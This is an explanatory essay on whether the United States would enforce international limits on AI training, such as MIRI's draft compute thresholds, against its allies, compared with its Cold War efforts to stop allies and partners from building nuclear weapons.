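# Would the United States enforce international AI limits against its own allies and partners?

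## What would it mean to enforce AI limits against an ally?

An international limit on artificial intelligence would be an agreement among governments not to build, or let anyone on their territory build, AI systems beyond a set level. No such binding limit exists as of December 2026, but detailed drafts are circulating. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, opened official talks on the subject this year.

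Most debate about an international agreement to limit AI concerns whether the United States and China could trust each other. A limit that applied only to those two countries would not cover the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's AI chips, the Dutch supplier of its machines, or the large data centres in Europe, the Gulf and elsewhere in East Asia. The United States defends, arms or does business with the countries where these are based. Enforcing a limit there would mean penalising an ally or partner, possibly over a project that does the United States no direct harm and earns American companies money.

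### What a limit would restrict

Developers train a modern AI model by running an enormous number of calculations over a large body of data on specialised chips. Each arithmetic operation is one FLOP. "Compute" usually means the chips and the data centres that house them. Other things equal, a model trained with more FLOP is more capable. Total FLOP is also convenient to regulate, because an inspector can estimate it from the number of chips and the hours they ran, without judging the finished model's abilities.

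The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American nonprofit whose researchers think superhuman AI built with current methods would most likely end in catastrophe. In November 2025, it published a draft agreement. According to MIRI's *Summary*, a government would have to report any training run above 10^22 FLOP and let international staff monitor it. Training above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal everywhere the agreement applied. The ban would start at 10^23 FLOP for post-training, the further work developers do on a model after the main run.

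These numbers are low. MIRI cites an estimate that by 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP, the earliest being OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023. The ban would therefore begin at less than a tenth of the computation used to train a model that is now more than three years old.

The draft would also require states to move any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 chips into a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, and a well-funded university lab might own about that many. MIRI starts with hardware because software is hard to monitor, while the chips pass through a handful of suppliers.

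An H100 chip can in theory perform about 10^15 operations a second, and a well-run training job gets perhaps 40 per cent of that. At that rate, 16 chips would take about 18 days to reach the monitoring threshold and about five years to reach the banned level. Ten thousand chips would pass the banned level in three days, so a forbidden run in a large data centre could finish before a foreign government had time to lodge a complaint.

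MIRI would also restrict research on new training methods that sharply raise a model's general abilities or cut the computation needed, techniques for spreading training across many sites, and more efficient AI chips. Narrow uses such as medical diagnosis and industrial automation would stay legal. The research limits may be the hardest part to enforce against a friendly country, since a British or Japanese university needs no export licence to develop a new algorithm.

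Negotiators might well settle on much higher thresholds than MIRI's, which could reduce the number of allies affected. Almost every rich country would have clusters to declare under a 16-chip limit, but if the ban applied only at the scale of today's largest training runs, Washington might have only a few friendly governments to worry about.

### Where the talks stand

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a government dialogue on AI. The previous official one was in May 2024, according to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026). By early September, the two sides were preparing for mid-month talks, which *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) described as the first of Trump's second term devoted to AI alone.

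Expectations for the Washington summit later that month were modest. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) quoted Trump's remark about the technology beforehand: "I want to leave it exactly where it is." The summit produced a standing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for the two governments to alert each other to serious AI incidents. The White House calls AI "super intelligence," or SI, Trump's preferred name for the field. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. Xinhua confirmed both agreements from the Chinese side in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) and said the next round would be in November.

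Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. That day Trump told the leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation" of AI and added that "we won't allow that to happen", according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). The Russian daily Kommersant, citing CBS News in *Трамп пообещал заблокировать любое «глобалистское регулирование» ИИ* (2026), has "globalist" where other accounts have "robust". If that version is right, he was objecting to international rules in particular.

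Trump sounded milder after meeting Xi. He told NBC, "We think it's good to have at least minimum guardrails," but conceded that "we didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two presidents had also agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved (Reuters, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has said how that would work in practice (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

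None of this restricts what anyone may train. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News, in *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but value AI too much as a way to compete to take "aggressive action together". Under current policy, the White House would be more likely to block a limit on AI development than to enforce one. The question about allies therefore assumes that a later administration, or this one after a bad enough scare, has signed one.

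MIRI answers the charge that this is fanciful by arguing that political will often appears only when a crisis hits. It outlines a gradual route in which the United States and China first pledge not to use AI against critical infrastructure, then set up secure channels and notify each other of major training runs, and only afterwards negotiate verified limits. The September incident channel looks like part of the middle stage. Other countries join near the end of this sequence, so allied governments would be signing up to thresholds that Washington and Beijing had already set.

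### Allies, partners and the nuclear precedent

American officials use the word "ally" loosely. Here it means a state with a US defence treaty, such as Germany and the United Kingdom through NATO, or Japan and South Korea through their own treaties. A "partner" works closely with Washington without a mutual defence treaty, as the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Israel and Taiwan do. Israel is legally a "major non-NATO ally" of the United States, which eases its access to arms but carries no promise of defence. Taiwan had a defence treaty until Washington ended it in 1980. American law now provides for arms sales to Taiwan but leaves open whether the United States would fight for it.

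A country's legal status as an ally or partner is a poor guide to how close it is to the United States, and some partners have more support in Congress than some allies do. But the status does affect what Washington can threaten. To stop protecting an ally, a president must break or weaken a written commitment, and every other state with a similar commitment will notice. He can cut arms deliveries to a partner or move forces away without breaking any treaty. However, the partner has also promised the United States less and may find it easier to look for another patron.

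The closest precedent is the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and MIRI modelled the opening article of its draft on the NPT's. The NPT lets the five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France and China) keep their weapons. All other members promise never to acquire one and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In exchange, they get access to civilian nuclear technology and a pledge from the five to pursue disarmament. Israel, India and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The treaty does not specify penalties. The agency can report a violator to the UN Security Council, where each of the five has a veto, so punishment has depended heavily on what powerful states, above all the United States, chose to do. A major difference is that the training ban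 in MIRI's draft would bind the United States and China too, so Washington would have to obey the rule it was enforcing.

### The rungs of enforcement

The United States could enforce AI limits against an ally through measures ranging from a private complaint to ending the alliance, and they differ mainly in how much they would harm US interests.

| Rung | What Washington does | What it costs Washington |
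|---|---|---|
| Private warning | Officials tell the other government that they know about the project and want it stopped | Very little |
| Public accusation | Officials name the violation and release evidence | A public quarrel, and intelligence sources at risk |
| Licence denial | The Commerce Department refuses to let chips or related technology go to that country | Lost sales for American companies |
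| Suspended cooperation | The government holds back arms, aid or joint technology projects | A weaker friend, and angry contractors |
| Sanctions | The Treasury freezes assets or bars dealings with named companies and officials | Damage to trade and to banks on both sides |
| Withdrawal of protection | The president removes forces or disowns the commitment to defend | The relationship itself, and the confidence of other allies |

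Licence denial is the measure closest to AI. An export licence is government permission to sell a controlled item abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules. Even China can buy some advanced chips under licence, the best being Nvidia's H200, Bessent told an interviewer in the remarks Reuters reported. BIS can refuse a licence without a vote in Congress or a public hearing, which makes refusal quick and easy to reverse. But refusal stops only future shipments and doesn't remove chips already installed. A country with 10,000 H100s in place could still breach the MIRI ban in three days.

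Sanctions laws often require the president to act once he finds a violation, but Congress usually lets him waive the penalty, commonly on national security grounds. The existence of a sanctions law is therefore weak evidence that the United States would penalise a friendly country. Military force is more severe than any measure in the table. MIRI's draft would permit it as a last resort, but it is hard to imagine an American president bombing a data centre in Japan.

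Milder measures, such as private warnings, work only if the other government believes that Washington will escalate. A private warning that succeeded and one that nobody followed up can look much the same in the historical record, because each may leave only a short cable. A better guide is whether the forbidden activity stopped and how far Washington escalated, or credibly threatened to escalate, to stop it. By that standard, a complaint is leniency, however stern its wording, if the activity continues and Washington does nothing more.

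### Diversion controls and development limits

The United States already restricts its allies' and partners' dealings in AI chips, but nearly all of those restrictions are aimed at a third country. They therefore don't prove that it would enforce an international AI limit against the allies and partners themselves.

A diversion control is meant to stop chips or computing capacity sold to one country from reaching another, usually China. One example is the Commerce Department's November 2026 rule, which Business Standard described as an effort to keep China and other adversaries from using American-designed processors offshore. A development limit, such as MIRI's 10^24 threshold, restricts what a state or company may itself train or build, whoever its allies are.

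Suppose a Gulf government buys 50,000 H100s. American officials enforcing a diversion control would check only whether the chips are still in its data center and whether any customer renting them is Chinese. If the government used the chips to train its own model with 10^25 FLOP, it would exceed MIRI's ban tenfold without diverting anything. Conversely, a dealer who smuggled a few dozen of the chips to a Chinese firm that only runs existing models would break the diversion control without any forbidden training taking place.

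The motives differ as much as the rules do. A diversion control serves American competition with China. Bessent said in November that US labs had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Under such a control, the partner loses some customers, and American companies go on selling to everyone else. To enforce a development limit, Washington would have to tell a friendly government to give up a capability it wants, and tell American suppliers to give up the sale. It would be doing so to honour a bargain with China, the rival that diversion controls exist to hold back.

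Controls on chip diversion and limits on AI development would still use many of the same enforcement tools. An official who can count the chips in a foreign data centre and demand a list of its customers has most of what is needed to check what the chips are computing. If Washington caps the total number of chips a partner may buy, it also caps what the partner can train, whatever the reason for the cap. Diversion controls are therefore decent evidence that the United States could enforce a development limit, but much weaker evidence that it would want to. Better evidence of willingness would be a case in which Washington stopped a friendly government from training its own model for its own use, with no Chinese customer involved.

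## When did Washington stop allies from building nuclear weapons?

Between the 1950s and the 1980s, the United States pressed West Germany, South Korea and Taiwan to give up nuclear weapons that they wanted for defence against communist adversaries Washington was helping them resist. American officials objected to these allies having such weapons at all and weren't worried that Bonn or Seoul would pass one to Moscow, so the pressure was much closer to enforcing a limit on development than to policing diversion.

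Roughly thirty states have at least considered building nuclear weapons since 1945, and Lanoszka (2018), in *Atomic Assurance*, counts more than half of them as aligned with the United States. Washington had promised to defend its allies, with nuclear weapons if necessary. But keeping that promise could have led to the destruction of American cities, and no ally could be certain that a future president would honor it.

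A bomb needs either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Reactors produce plutonium, and a reprocessing plant separates it chemically from the used fuel. Since plutonium can also fuel power stations, a government can buy such a plant and say, perhaps truthfully, that it only wants electricity. Washington's disputes with South Korea and Taiwan were mostly over reprocessing, and came long before either had anything that looked like a weapon.

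### West Germany, 1954–1969

Konrad Adenauer, the West German chancellor, promised in 1954 not to manufacture nuclear weapons on his country's soil, as part of the deal that brought it into NATO, but the promise did not rule out a joint project abroad. In 1956, the *New York Times* ran an unsubstantiated report that American troops would leave. According to HCSS (2020), a Dutch research institute, the report was enough for Adenauer to start talks with France and Italy about a joint nuclear programme. Charles de Gaulle ended the collaboration after he came to power in France in 1958. Washington could learn of Bonn's interest without spies, since the West German parliament publicly debated nuclear arms for the country's forces that year.

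The American guarantee to West Germany was about as strong as a guarantee can be. Miller (2016), in *Article Review 50*, lists hundreds of thousands of US troops, a formal treaty, and American nuclear weapons stationed in West Germany, to which German soldiers had physical access. Bonn remained interested in a bomb despite this protection, which suggests that protection alone does not remove the desire for one.

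*Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (Gerzhoy 2015) uses the West German case to argue that protection alone does not stop an ally from seeking nuclear weapons. An ally in a dangerous place will always worry that its patron might leave one day, however many troops are there now, and will want a bomb as insurance. To stop it, the patron has to threaten to withdraw its protection if the ally goes ahead, and promise to keep protecting it if the ally complies. Without the promise, the ally has no reason to comply, because it expects to be abandoned either way. Gerzhoy expects the combination to succeed only where the ally depends heavily on the patron's forces, as West Germany did.

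The sharpest American threats came in the early 1960s, when Adenauer was drawing closer to de Gaulle and Washington feared that the two would build a European bloc outside its control. American officials let West Germany know that it could not count on US protection if it followed French policy. They also offered a substitute for a national bomb, the Multilateral Force, a proposed fleet of nuclear-armed ships with crews from several NATO countries. President Lyndon Johnson later abandoned the idea, and West German interest in nuclear weapons revived. West Germany signed the NPT in November 1969, after Washington and Moscow had made the question of a German bomb part of their negotiations.

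Miller finds the evidence of coercion convincing but thinks Gerzhoy is vague about the promise. Gerzhoy emphasises American troops and consultation on strategy, yet both were still in place when Johnson dropped the Multilateral Force and Bonn began to waver, so a share in controlling the weapons seems to have mattered too. Domestic politics also partly explains the timing of the signature. Willy Brandt, who wanted better relations with the East, had become chancellor only the month before, and his predecessors had faced much the same American pressure without signing.

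Miller also asks why an ally would start a programme if it could foresee the threats. He suggests that the United States had no reputation for enforcing non-proliferation before the 1970s, so West Germany may not have expected such harsh treatment. If he is right, the first ally to test a new rule is likely to doubt that Washington will enforce it.

West Germany signed the treaty fifteen years after Adenauer's pledge. It renounced nuclear weapons and accepted inspections, but Lanoszka points out that it kept the ability to enrich uranium and reprocess fuel. It therefore still had much of what it would need to build a weapon if it changed its mind.

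### South Korea, 1974–1976

South Korea was poorer and far more dependent on the United States. It had sent about 50,000 troops to fight beside the Americans in Vietnam, partly because it believed this would keep American troops in Korea. In 1970, President Richard Nixon announced that he would withdraw a division anyway, about 20,000 of the more than 60,000 troops there. Park Chung-hee, the general who ruled South Korea, protested, and that year he set up two defence agencies to study building a bomb. The number of American nuclear weapons in Korea had not changed, so the case is some of Lanoszka's better evidence that allies judge a security guarantee by the soldiers on the ground.

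South Korea's weapons programme, Project 890, started small. According to a declassified 1978 CIA report cited in *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb* (Hayes and Moon, 2011), one physicist and one explosives technician did the early design work from 1972, and President Park authorised a proper effort only in late 1974. The design team grew to about fifty people, who squabbled and made little progress.

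The team also had no plutonium. South Korea's agreement with the United States barred it from reprocessing American fuel without consent, so it turned to France. *The Falling-Out of Nuclear Suppliers* (Choi and Lee, 2024) dates its memorandum with the French atomic energy commission to October 1974, and its contract with the French firm Saint-Gobain Techniques Nouvelles for a pilot reprocessing plant to 12 April 1975. American officials calculated that the plant could separate 20 kilograms of plutonium in a year of continuous operation, enough for about three bombs of the type dropped on Nagasaki.

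Washington pieced this together from fragmentary reports. India had tested a nuclear device in May 1974 using plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor, and American diplomats were watching for the next country to try. In July, the embassy in Seoul reported a "visceral feeling" that senior defence planners wanted a bomb (Burr, 2017, *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I*). By November, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger's staff had heard that Park had told Korean journalists he wanted bombs by 1977. A French diplomat then confirmed to an American official that France was negotiating the sale. The National Security Archive's *Stopping Korea Going Nuclear, Part II* (2017) credits the CIA officer Richard Lawless with uncovering the secret programme in early 1975. In January 1975, American intelligence agencies concluded that South Korea could have nuclear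 weapons and missiles within ten years.

American officials spent the first half of 1975 seeking support from the other suppliers. The French said they would not object if Seoul cancelled the French contract, provided it covered the firm's termination costs. Canada, which was selling South Korea a power reactor, wanted a veto over reprocessing the fuel and pushed Park into ratifying the NPT that spring. Ambassador Richard Sneider did not ask Seoul outright to cancel the contract until late summer. He warned that Congress would otherwise refuse loans from the Export-Import Bank, the US government's export lender, for South Korea's second nuclear power station, Kori-2.

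Seoul refused in September and again in October. Its ministers said the plant was for study, offered to let Americans inspect it, and asked why Japan could have a much larger one. Sneider replied that Japan did not share an armed border with North Korea. He reported to Washington that the South Koreans deeply resented the difference in treatment. Their complaint was hard to answer because South Korea had by then ratified the NPT and Japan had not.

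In November, Kissinger's aides Philip Habib and Winston Lord urged him to press harder. In a secret memorandum, *Korean Reprocessing* (1975), they saw "an element of bluff" in Park's position and proposed warning him that the administration would withdraw its request to Congress for $249 million in reactor credits. Sneider, who had argued in the spring against "pussy-footing", now favoured the softer approach of asking Park to postpone the plant for two or three years, while hinting that Washington understood his interest in a bomb later on. Habib and Lord thought this would open the United States to blackmail, and Kissinger chose to put pressure on Park.

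In a cable of 19 December, the State Department's *ROK Nuclear Reprocessing* (1975), Kissinger told Sneider to see Park personally unless the Koreans agreed to cancel their reprocessing plant. South Korean officials had begun asking what nuclear help they might get in return, and Kissinger suspected that they were stalling. He wanted an assurance that they would drop the plant before he discussed details. Seoul cancelled it in January 1976. The History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions* reports that Kissinger and his Canadian counterpart agreed they had dealt the plans a "knockout blow".

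Park held out for about five months after the first direct request. Washington threatened to suspend cooperation, one of the escalating measures described earlier, and Seoul gave way before Washington had to carry out the threat.

### Did threats to the alliance matter?

Lanoszka disputes the usual account, in which Washington threatens to abandon South Korea and Park gives in. He thinks American coercion gets too much credit in general, and that threats to end an alliance work particularly poorly. The ally wants a bomb because it fears abandonment, so threatening to abandon it makes the fear worse. He argues that a patron has the most leverage over an ally that has already started a programme when the ally depends on it economically and technologically, and that without such dependence Washington will struggle to stop the programme.

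South Korea was heavily dependent in this way. Imports had grown from under 10 per cent of its energy supply to more than half by the early 1970s, and it was counting on nuclear power to replace some of the oil and coal. It needed American reactors, American loans to pay for them and American-enriched uranium to run them, which together were worth far more to it than the French plant.

The November memorandum largely supports him. In it, Habib and Lord proposed threatening to withhold nearly all nuclear commerce: the credits, future government cooperation and permission to reprocess American fuel. They expressly ruled out "threats to our political and security relationship". They wanted Sneider to tell the Koreans that cancellation mattered to the overall relationship, which a nervous ally might well have heard as a threat, but they did not think they were threatening to leave.

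The evidence from the following months is less clear. Lanoszka himself quotes a British ambassador's note of a conversation with Sneider, who said he was under orders to tell Park that the Americans would cut off all economic aid and withdraw their nuclear weapons from Korea. The note is undated, but the orders to go straight to Park are consistent with Kissinger's December cable. Lanoszka treats the conversation as better evidence than interviews from decades later. He is right that removing the weapons would not have ended the treaty, but it would still have been a serious military threat. If Sneider delivered that threat, Park feared more than the loss of reactor finance.

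Park cancelled a contract in January 1976, but Project 890 continued until December. In between, according to the CIA report that Hayes and Moon use, American officials told South Korean leaders directly that the programme endangered the alliance. The journalist Don Oberdorfer wrote that Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld warned in May 1976 of a review of the whole relationship. Lanoszka distrusts Oberdorfer's account because it rests on a much later Korean interview, and he finds the wording vague. The CIA also attributed the suspension to reasons that had little to do with Washington. The weapons team had performed badly, and South Korea had no immediate need for a bomb.

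Choi and Lee put more weight on France. Its president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, wanted American help with missiles and computers for France's nuclear forces and kept delaying approval of the Korean plant, although his atomic energy commission was keen to sell. In December 1975 the French firm told a South Korean official that Giscard doubted Seoul's peaceful intentions. Seoul cancelled a few weeks later. In their account, Park had come to realise he would never receive the plant, and he gave it up after using it to bargain for as much as he could get.

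Lanoszka's explanation seems about right for the contract if we add that cutting off the supplier mattered as much as pressuring the buyer. It is less convincing for the weapons programme as a whole, where warnings about the alliance probably played some part. The documents don't show how large that part was, and some key records remain classified.

Gerzhoy and Lanoszka agree more about reassurance than about threats. President Gerald Ford's administration shelved further troop cuts while it pressed Park over the plant. When North Korean soldiers killed two American officers in August 1976, the administration sent B-52 bombers and warships to the peninsula, a stronger response than Park had expected. Hayes and Moon think such displays were the main reason he backed down that year. Korda (2018) concludes from the wider history that a patron that relies only on guarantees, or only on threats,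 tends to encourage an ally to hedge, which means stopping short of a bomb but keeping the means to build one.

South Korea was also easy to pressure because its programme was at an early stage and relied on imported technology that only a few countries could have supplied. Lanoszka contrasts it with Japan, where the United States had leverage over the nuclear industry but held back from using it, and where broader economic sanctions would have hurt the American economy too. Success against Seoul is therefore weak evidence about what Washington would do to a richer ally.

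### South Korea's second attempt

Jimmy Carter nearly undid Ford's settlement. He had campaigned on withdrawing American troops from South Korea, and in May 1977 he ordered all ground forces out by 1982. The withdrawal was to include American nuclear weapons. Park had already told his economic adviser in November 1976, the month Carter was elected, to develop the full nuclear industry quietly. In December 1976, the month Park suspended Project 890, his government set up an institute for nuclear fuel technology. South Korea resumed missile work in September 1977.

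Carter wanted Park to know that any move to build a bomb would end the security relationship. This threat was much blunter than anything Ford's officials had written, but it was weaker because Carter already planned to remove most of what Park stood to lose. Gerzhoy's theory would predict this difficulty, because the threat came without a believable promise that the United States would stay.

It is unclear how far South Korea went. The CIA reported in June 1978 that it had found no sign of weapons design, enrichment or reprocessing, although Korean nuclear researchers told their contacts that some work should continue to keep the weapons option open. By then Washington had insisted that the new institute only test used fuel rods, not reprocess them. Carter eventually dropped the troop withdrawal, and Park's intelligence chief shot him dead in October 1979. But in the early 1980s South Korean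 scientists broke safeguards commitments by experimenting with plutonium. "Tried again" is fair if it means that Seoul kept acquiring skills it had promised not to use, but nobody has shown that it restarted a full weapons programme.

### Taiwan, 1976–1988

Taiwan's return to weapons work was more serious. Its leaders had begun working towards a bomb after China's first nuclear test in 1964. Canada sold them a research reactor of the same type that India used to make plutonium for its 1974 test, and Taiwan's Institute of Nuclear Energy Research built laboratories nearby to handle the fuel. Like Park's government, Taiwan's said the work was for peaceful purposes.

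In 1976, after international inspections and American intelligence had raised suspicions, Washington demanded that Taiwan stop the work. Premier Chiang Ching-kuo promised that September that Taiwan would not reprocess fuel. The following month, President Ford said publicly that he had got both South Korea and Taiwan to cancel their reprocessing plans. American officials remained suspicious of Taiwan and made tougher demands in 1977, and Taiwan temporarily shut down the reactor and dismantled its reprocessing laboratory. American officials raised new questions in 1978.

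Chiang had few good options. Taiwan depended on the United States for arms and for the reactors and fuel behind its fast-growing nuclear power industry. Washington recognised Beijing in 1979, and the end of the defence treaty turned Taiwan from an ally into a partner partway through the dispute. Losing the treaty gave Taiwan more reason to want a bomb, but also made it more dependent on the support Washington still chose to give.

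During the 1980s the institute quietly resumed work and began building another facility that could separate plutonium. Its deputy director, Chang Hsien-yi, had been passing information to the CIA for several years. In January 1988 the agency brought him and his family to the United States. Washington used Chang's evidence to confront Taiwan just after the death of Chiang, who had become president. Within about two months, Taiwan had permanently shut down the reactor and agreed to dismantle the new facility.

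Ending Taiwan's program took about twelve years from Taiwan's first promise. The threat that worked in 1988 was much the same as the one in 1976, since Taiwan had depended on American arms and nuclear fuel throughout. The difference was that the Americans now had proof from inside the institute and demanded that Taiwan give up the reactor, a source of plutonium they had let it keep in 1977.

Lanoszka also questions whether other governments learned much about American resolve from the South Korean and Taiwanese cases, because Washington applied most of its pressure in private to avoid alarming China and Japan. Miller argues that the crackdown did deter later programmes by making the threat of sanctions credible. It could hardly have deterred governments that didn't hear of it, though some did hear through Ford's speech and leaks to the press. Even South Korea and Taiwan resumed forbidden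 work once they felt less protected. Catching them took inspectors, diplomats who kept asking questions and, in Taiwan's case, a spy whom the CIA had kept in place long after Taiwan's government first promised to stop.

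## When did Washington let friendly states keep the bomb?

American presidents also tried to stop Israel and Pakistan from getting nuclear weapons, and warned each that it could lose American support. Both countries built the bomb anyway, and Washington did not make either give it up. Neither partner had joined the NPT, so American officials were enforcing US policy, and later US statutes, against governments that had broken no treaty.

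### Kennedy and the Dimona visits

In 1957 France secretly agreed to help Israel build a nuclear complex near Dimona, in the Negev desert. American intelligence discovered it in late 1960. Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion then told the Israeli parliament that it was a research reactor, but the plans included a six-storey underground plant for separating plutonium. *How Israel Deceived the U.S. and Built the Bomb* (Cohen and Burr, 2025) describes a December 1960 American intelligence report that mentioned a separation plant. Analysts left the plant out of later estimates and, until at least 1967, assumed that Israel had not yet decided whether to build one.

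American scientists toured Dimona in 1961 and 1962, but the Israelis stage-managed both tours, according to Cohen and Burr in *Kennedy, Dimona and the Nuclear Proliferation Problem*. In January 1963 US intelligence estimated that the reactor could produce enough plutonium for one or two weapons a year. President John F. Kennedy began demanding two visits a year that April. According to a State Department memorandum published by the National Security Archive (2019), the visits were set at that interval because, without inspections, Israel could unload the reactor every six months to get the most fuel for making weapons-grade plutonium. Israel later reprocessed its fuel on that schedule.

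Ben-Gurion tried to change the subject by asking for an American security guarantee, since Egypt, Syria and Iraq had just proclaimed a military union to liberate Palestine. Kennedy thought a guarantee would damage relations with the Arab states and kept pressing about Dimona. In a letter dated 15 June, he wrote that American support for Israel could be "seriously jeopardized" if Washington could not get reliable information about the reactor. Ben-Gurion resigned before the ambassador could deliver it, so Kennedy sent much the same letter to his successor, Levi Eshkol, on 5 July. The National Security Archive calls the demands unprecedented because the United States had not helped to build Dimona and Israel had violated no agreement there.

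Eshkol took more than six weeks to reply. He accepted regular visits in principle but avoided committing to two a year. Kennedy had won this concession in under five months by threatening the US relationship with Israel, one of the most severe measures he had. By Gerzhoy's reasoning, though, the threat was incomplete because Israel felt unprotected and Kennedy was not offering to protect it in exchange for giving up the bomb.

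American teams visited Israel's Dimona reactor once a year from 1964 to 1969. For the January 1965 visit, the State Department wanted at least two days on site, access to operating records and the right to take independent measurements. Prime Minister Levi Eshkol refused, insisting that the Americans were "invited guests" and not inspectors. Cohen and Burr (2021) write in *How Israel Built a Nuclear Program Right Under the Americans' Noses* that Washington did not push back. The team got ten hours on a Saturday, and its hosts ended the visit before it had seen inside every building. The team still reported that there was no near-term possibility of a weapons programme at the site.

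Israel completed the underground reprocessing plant at Dimona in 1965 and began producing weapons-grade plutonium in 1966. In March 1967 the head of the State Department's intelligence bureau relayed a report from sources in Tel Aviv that Israel had finished the plant, or soon would, and was running the reactor at full capacity to make weapons. The next American team visited in late April and wrote that Dimona had no reprocessing plant, either built or under construction. About a month later, on the eve of the Six-Day War, Israel assembled two or three nuclear devices.

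Kennedy's threat had secured access, but Israel narrowed the terms and President Lyndon Johnson's officials accepted them. The lack of enforcement was partly an intelligence failure, since officials who trusted the inspectors' findings had no reason to punish Israel. But the inspectors might have learned more with stronger backing. After the last visit, in July 1969, American participants complained that their government was "not prepared to support a real 'inspection' effort".

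### Nixon, Meir and the 1969 understanding

By 1968 Israel wanted to buy F-4 Phantom jets, which gave Washington new leverage. Paul Warnke, the Pentagon official who negotiated the sale, tried to link it to Israel signing the NPT and failed. He also tried to establish what Israel meant by a promise it had been making since 1965, not to be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons to the Middle East. Ambassador Yitzhak Rabin said a country introduced a weapon by testing it or officially acknowledging it, while Warnke thought having all the parts was enough. According to Burr and Cohen (2014), Johnson told Warnke to back off, and each government kept its own definition in the letters that closed the deal.

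Richard Nixon took office in January 1969, before the jets were delivered. His officials agreed that Israel should sign the NPT and halt its weapons programme, but they disagreed on how hard to push. The State Department wanted to start with persuasion and get tougher if that failed, while the Pentagon wanted to press hard from the start. David Packard, the deputy defence secretary, wrote in July that doing otherwise "would involve us in a conspiracy with Israel".

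Henry Kissinger, then Nixon's national security adviser, saw a real chance that nothing would stop the Israeli programme, and was moving towards the smaller goal of keeping it secret. He thought it would disturb the region much less that way. "Public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself," he wrote on a draft memorandum to Nixon. The president let his officials question Rabin but would not let them use the Phantoms as leverage. On 29 July, Packard and Elliot Richardson, the acting secretary of state, asked Rabin about the definition of "introduce", the NPT and Israel's missiles. Rabin gave no answers and later suggested leaving the matter to Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir.

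Nixon and Meir met alone on 26 September. No record of their agreement seems to exist in either country's archives, so historians have reconstructed it from what officials wrote afterwards. The National Security Archive's *Israel Crosses the Threshold* (2006) concludes that Meir probably promised not to test a weapon, declare one or let the programme become visible. Nixon stopped pressing. In October Rabin said that Israel would not become a nuclear power and would decide about the NPT after its election. Kissinger told Nixon that such assurances would look good on the record and provide a "rationale for standing down". The following February, Rabin told Kissinger that Israel did not intend to sign. The White House ended the Dimona visits without telling lower-level officials, one of whom was still trying to arrange a visit in June 1970.

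Nixon's reasons for overruling his advisers remain partly a guess. Miller and Scheinman, in *Israel, India, and Pakistan*, point to Israel's domestic support in the United States and to Nixon and Kissinger's view of it as a strategic ally. Timing probably mattered too. Ford's officials could ask South Korea to cancel a plant that had not yet been built, but Israel already had weapons, so Nixon would have had to make it disarm.

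In October 1975 a congressman asked the State Department what it knew about Israel's nuclear programme. The CIA was willing to say it believed Israel had produced nuclear weapons, but the State Department refused to go that far, partly because a leak would cause trouble in the Middle East. The next year, Congress passed the first of several laws that made American aid depend on whether a president was willing to state such facts.

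### How the sanctions laws worked

Four amendments mattered in Pakistan's case, each named after the member of Congress who sponsored it.

| Law | What it penalised | If the president said nothing | How he could keep aid flowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symington (1976) | Trading in uranium-enrichment technology outside international safeguards | Aid continued | Waive the ban, a power Congress granted for Pakistan in 1981 |
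| Glenn (1977) | Above all, a nuclear explosion by a state without recognised nuclear status | Aid continued | Waive the ban, under powers Congress granted after the 1998 tests |
| Solarz (1985) | Illegally seeking American goods for a nuclear explosive | Aid continued | Waive the ban for the "common defense and security" |
| Pressler (1985) | Pakistan's possession of a nuclear explosive device | Aid stopped | Certify each year that Pakistan had no device |

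The Symington amendment bars economic and military aid, but the U.S. Code's *Nuclear enrichment transfers* applies the ban only to a country that "the President determines" has delivered or received enrichment technology. Even if the CIA were certain of a violation, aid would continue until the president made that determination. The Glenn amendment also requires a presidential determination, according to the Congressional Research Service, although a president would find it much harder to overlook a nuclear explosion than a shipment of centrifuge parts.

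Congress wrote the Pressler amendment for Pakistan alone. Under the text in the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, aid stopped unless the president certified in writing each fiscal year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device and that American aid would significantly reduce the risk of its getting one. The amendment at first covered nearly all assistance, but Congress narrowed it to military aid in 1996. The test was easier to pass than it looks, because a country with enough enriched uranium, a working design and unassembled parts arguably did not yet "possess" a device.

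A president who waives a penalty, unlike one who makes a favourable finding, concedes the violation or at least does not dispute it. In December 1981 Congress allowed the president to waive the Symington amendment's penalties for Pakistan until September 1987, and by 1993 it had extended that deadline six times.

### Pakistan and the Afghan war

President Jimmy Carter cut off aid to Pakistan under the Symington Amendment in 1979, after American intelligence discovered that the country was secretly building a uranium-enrichment plant at Kahuta. Hathaway (2000), in *Confrontation and Retreat*, notes that from 1982 to 1990 the United States could give Pakistan aid only because presidents waived the amendment.

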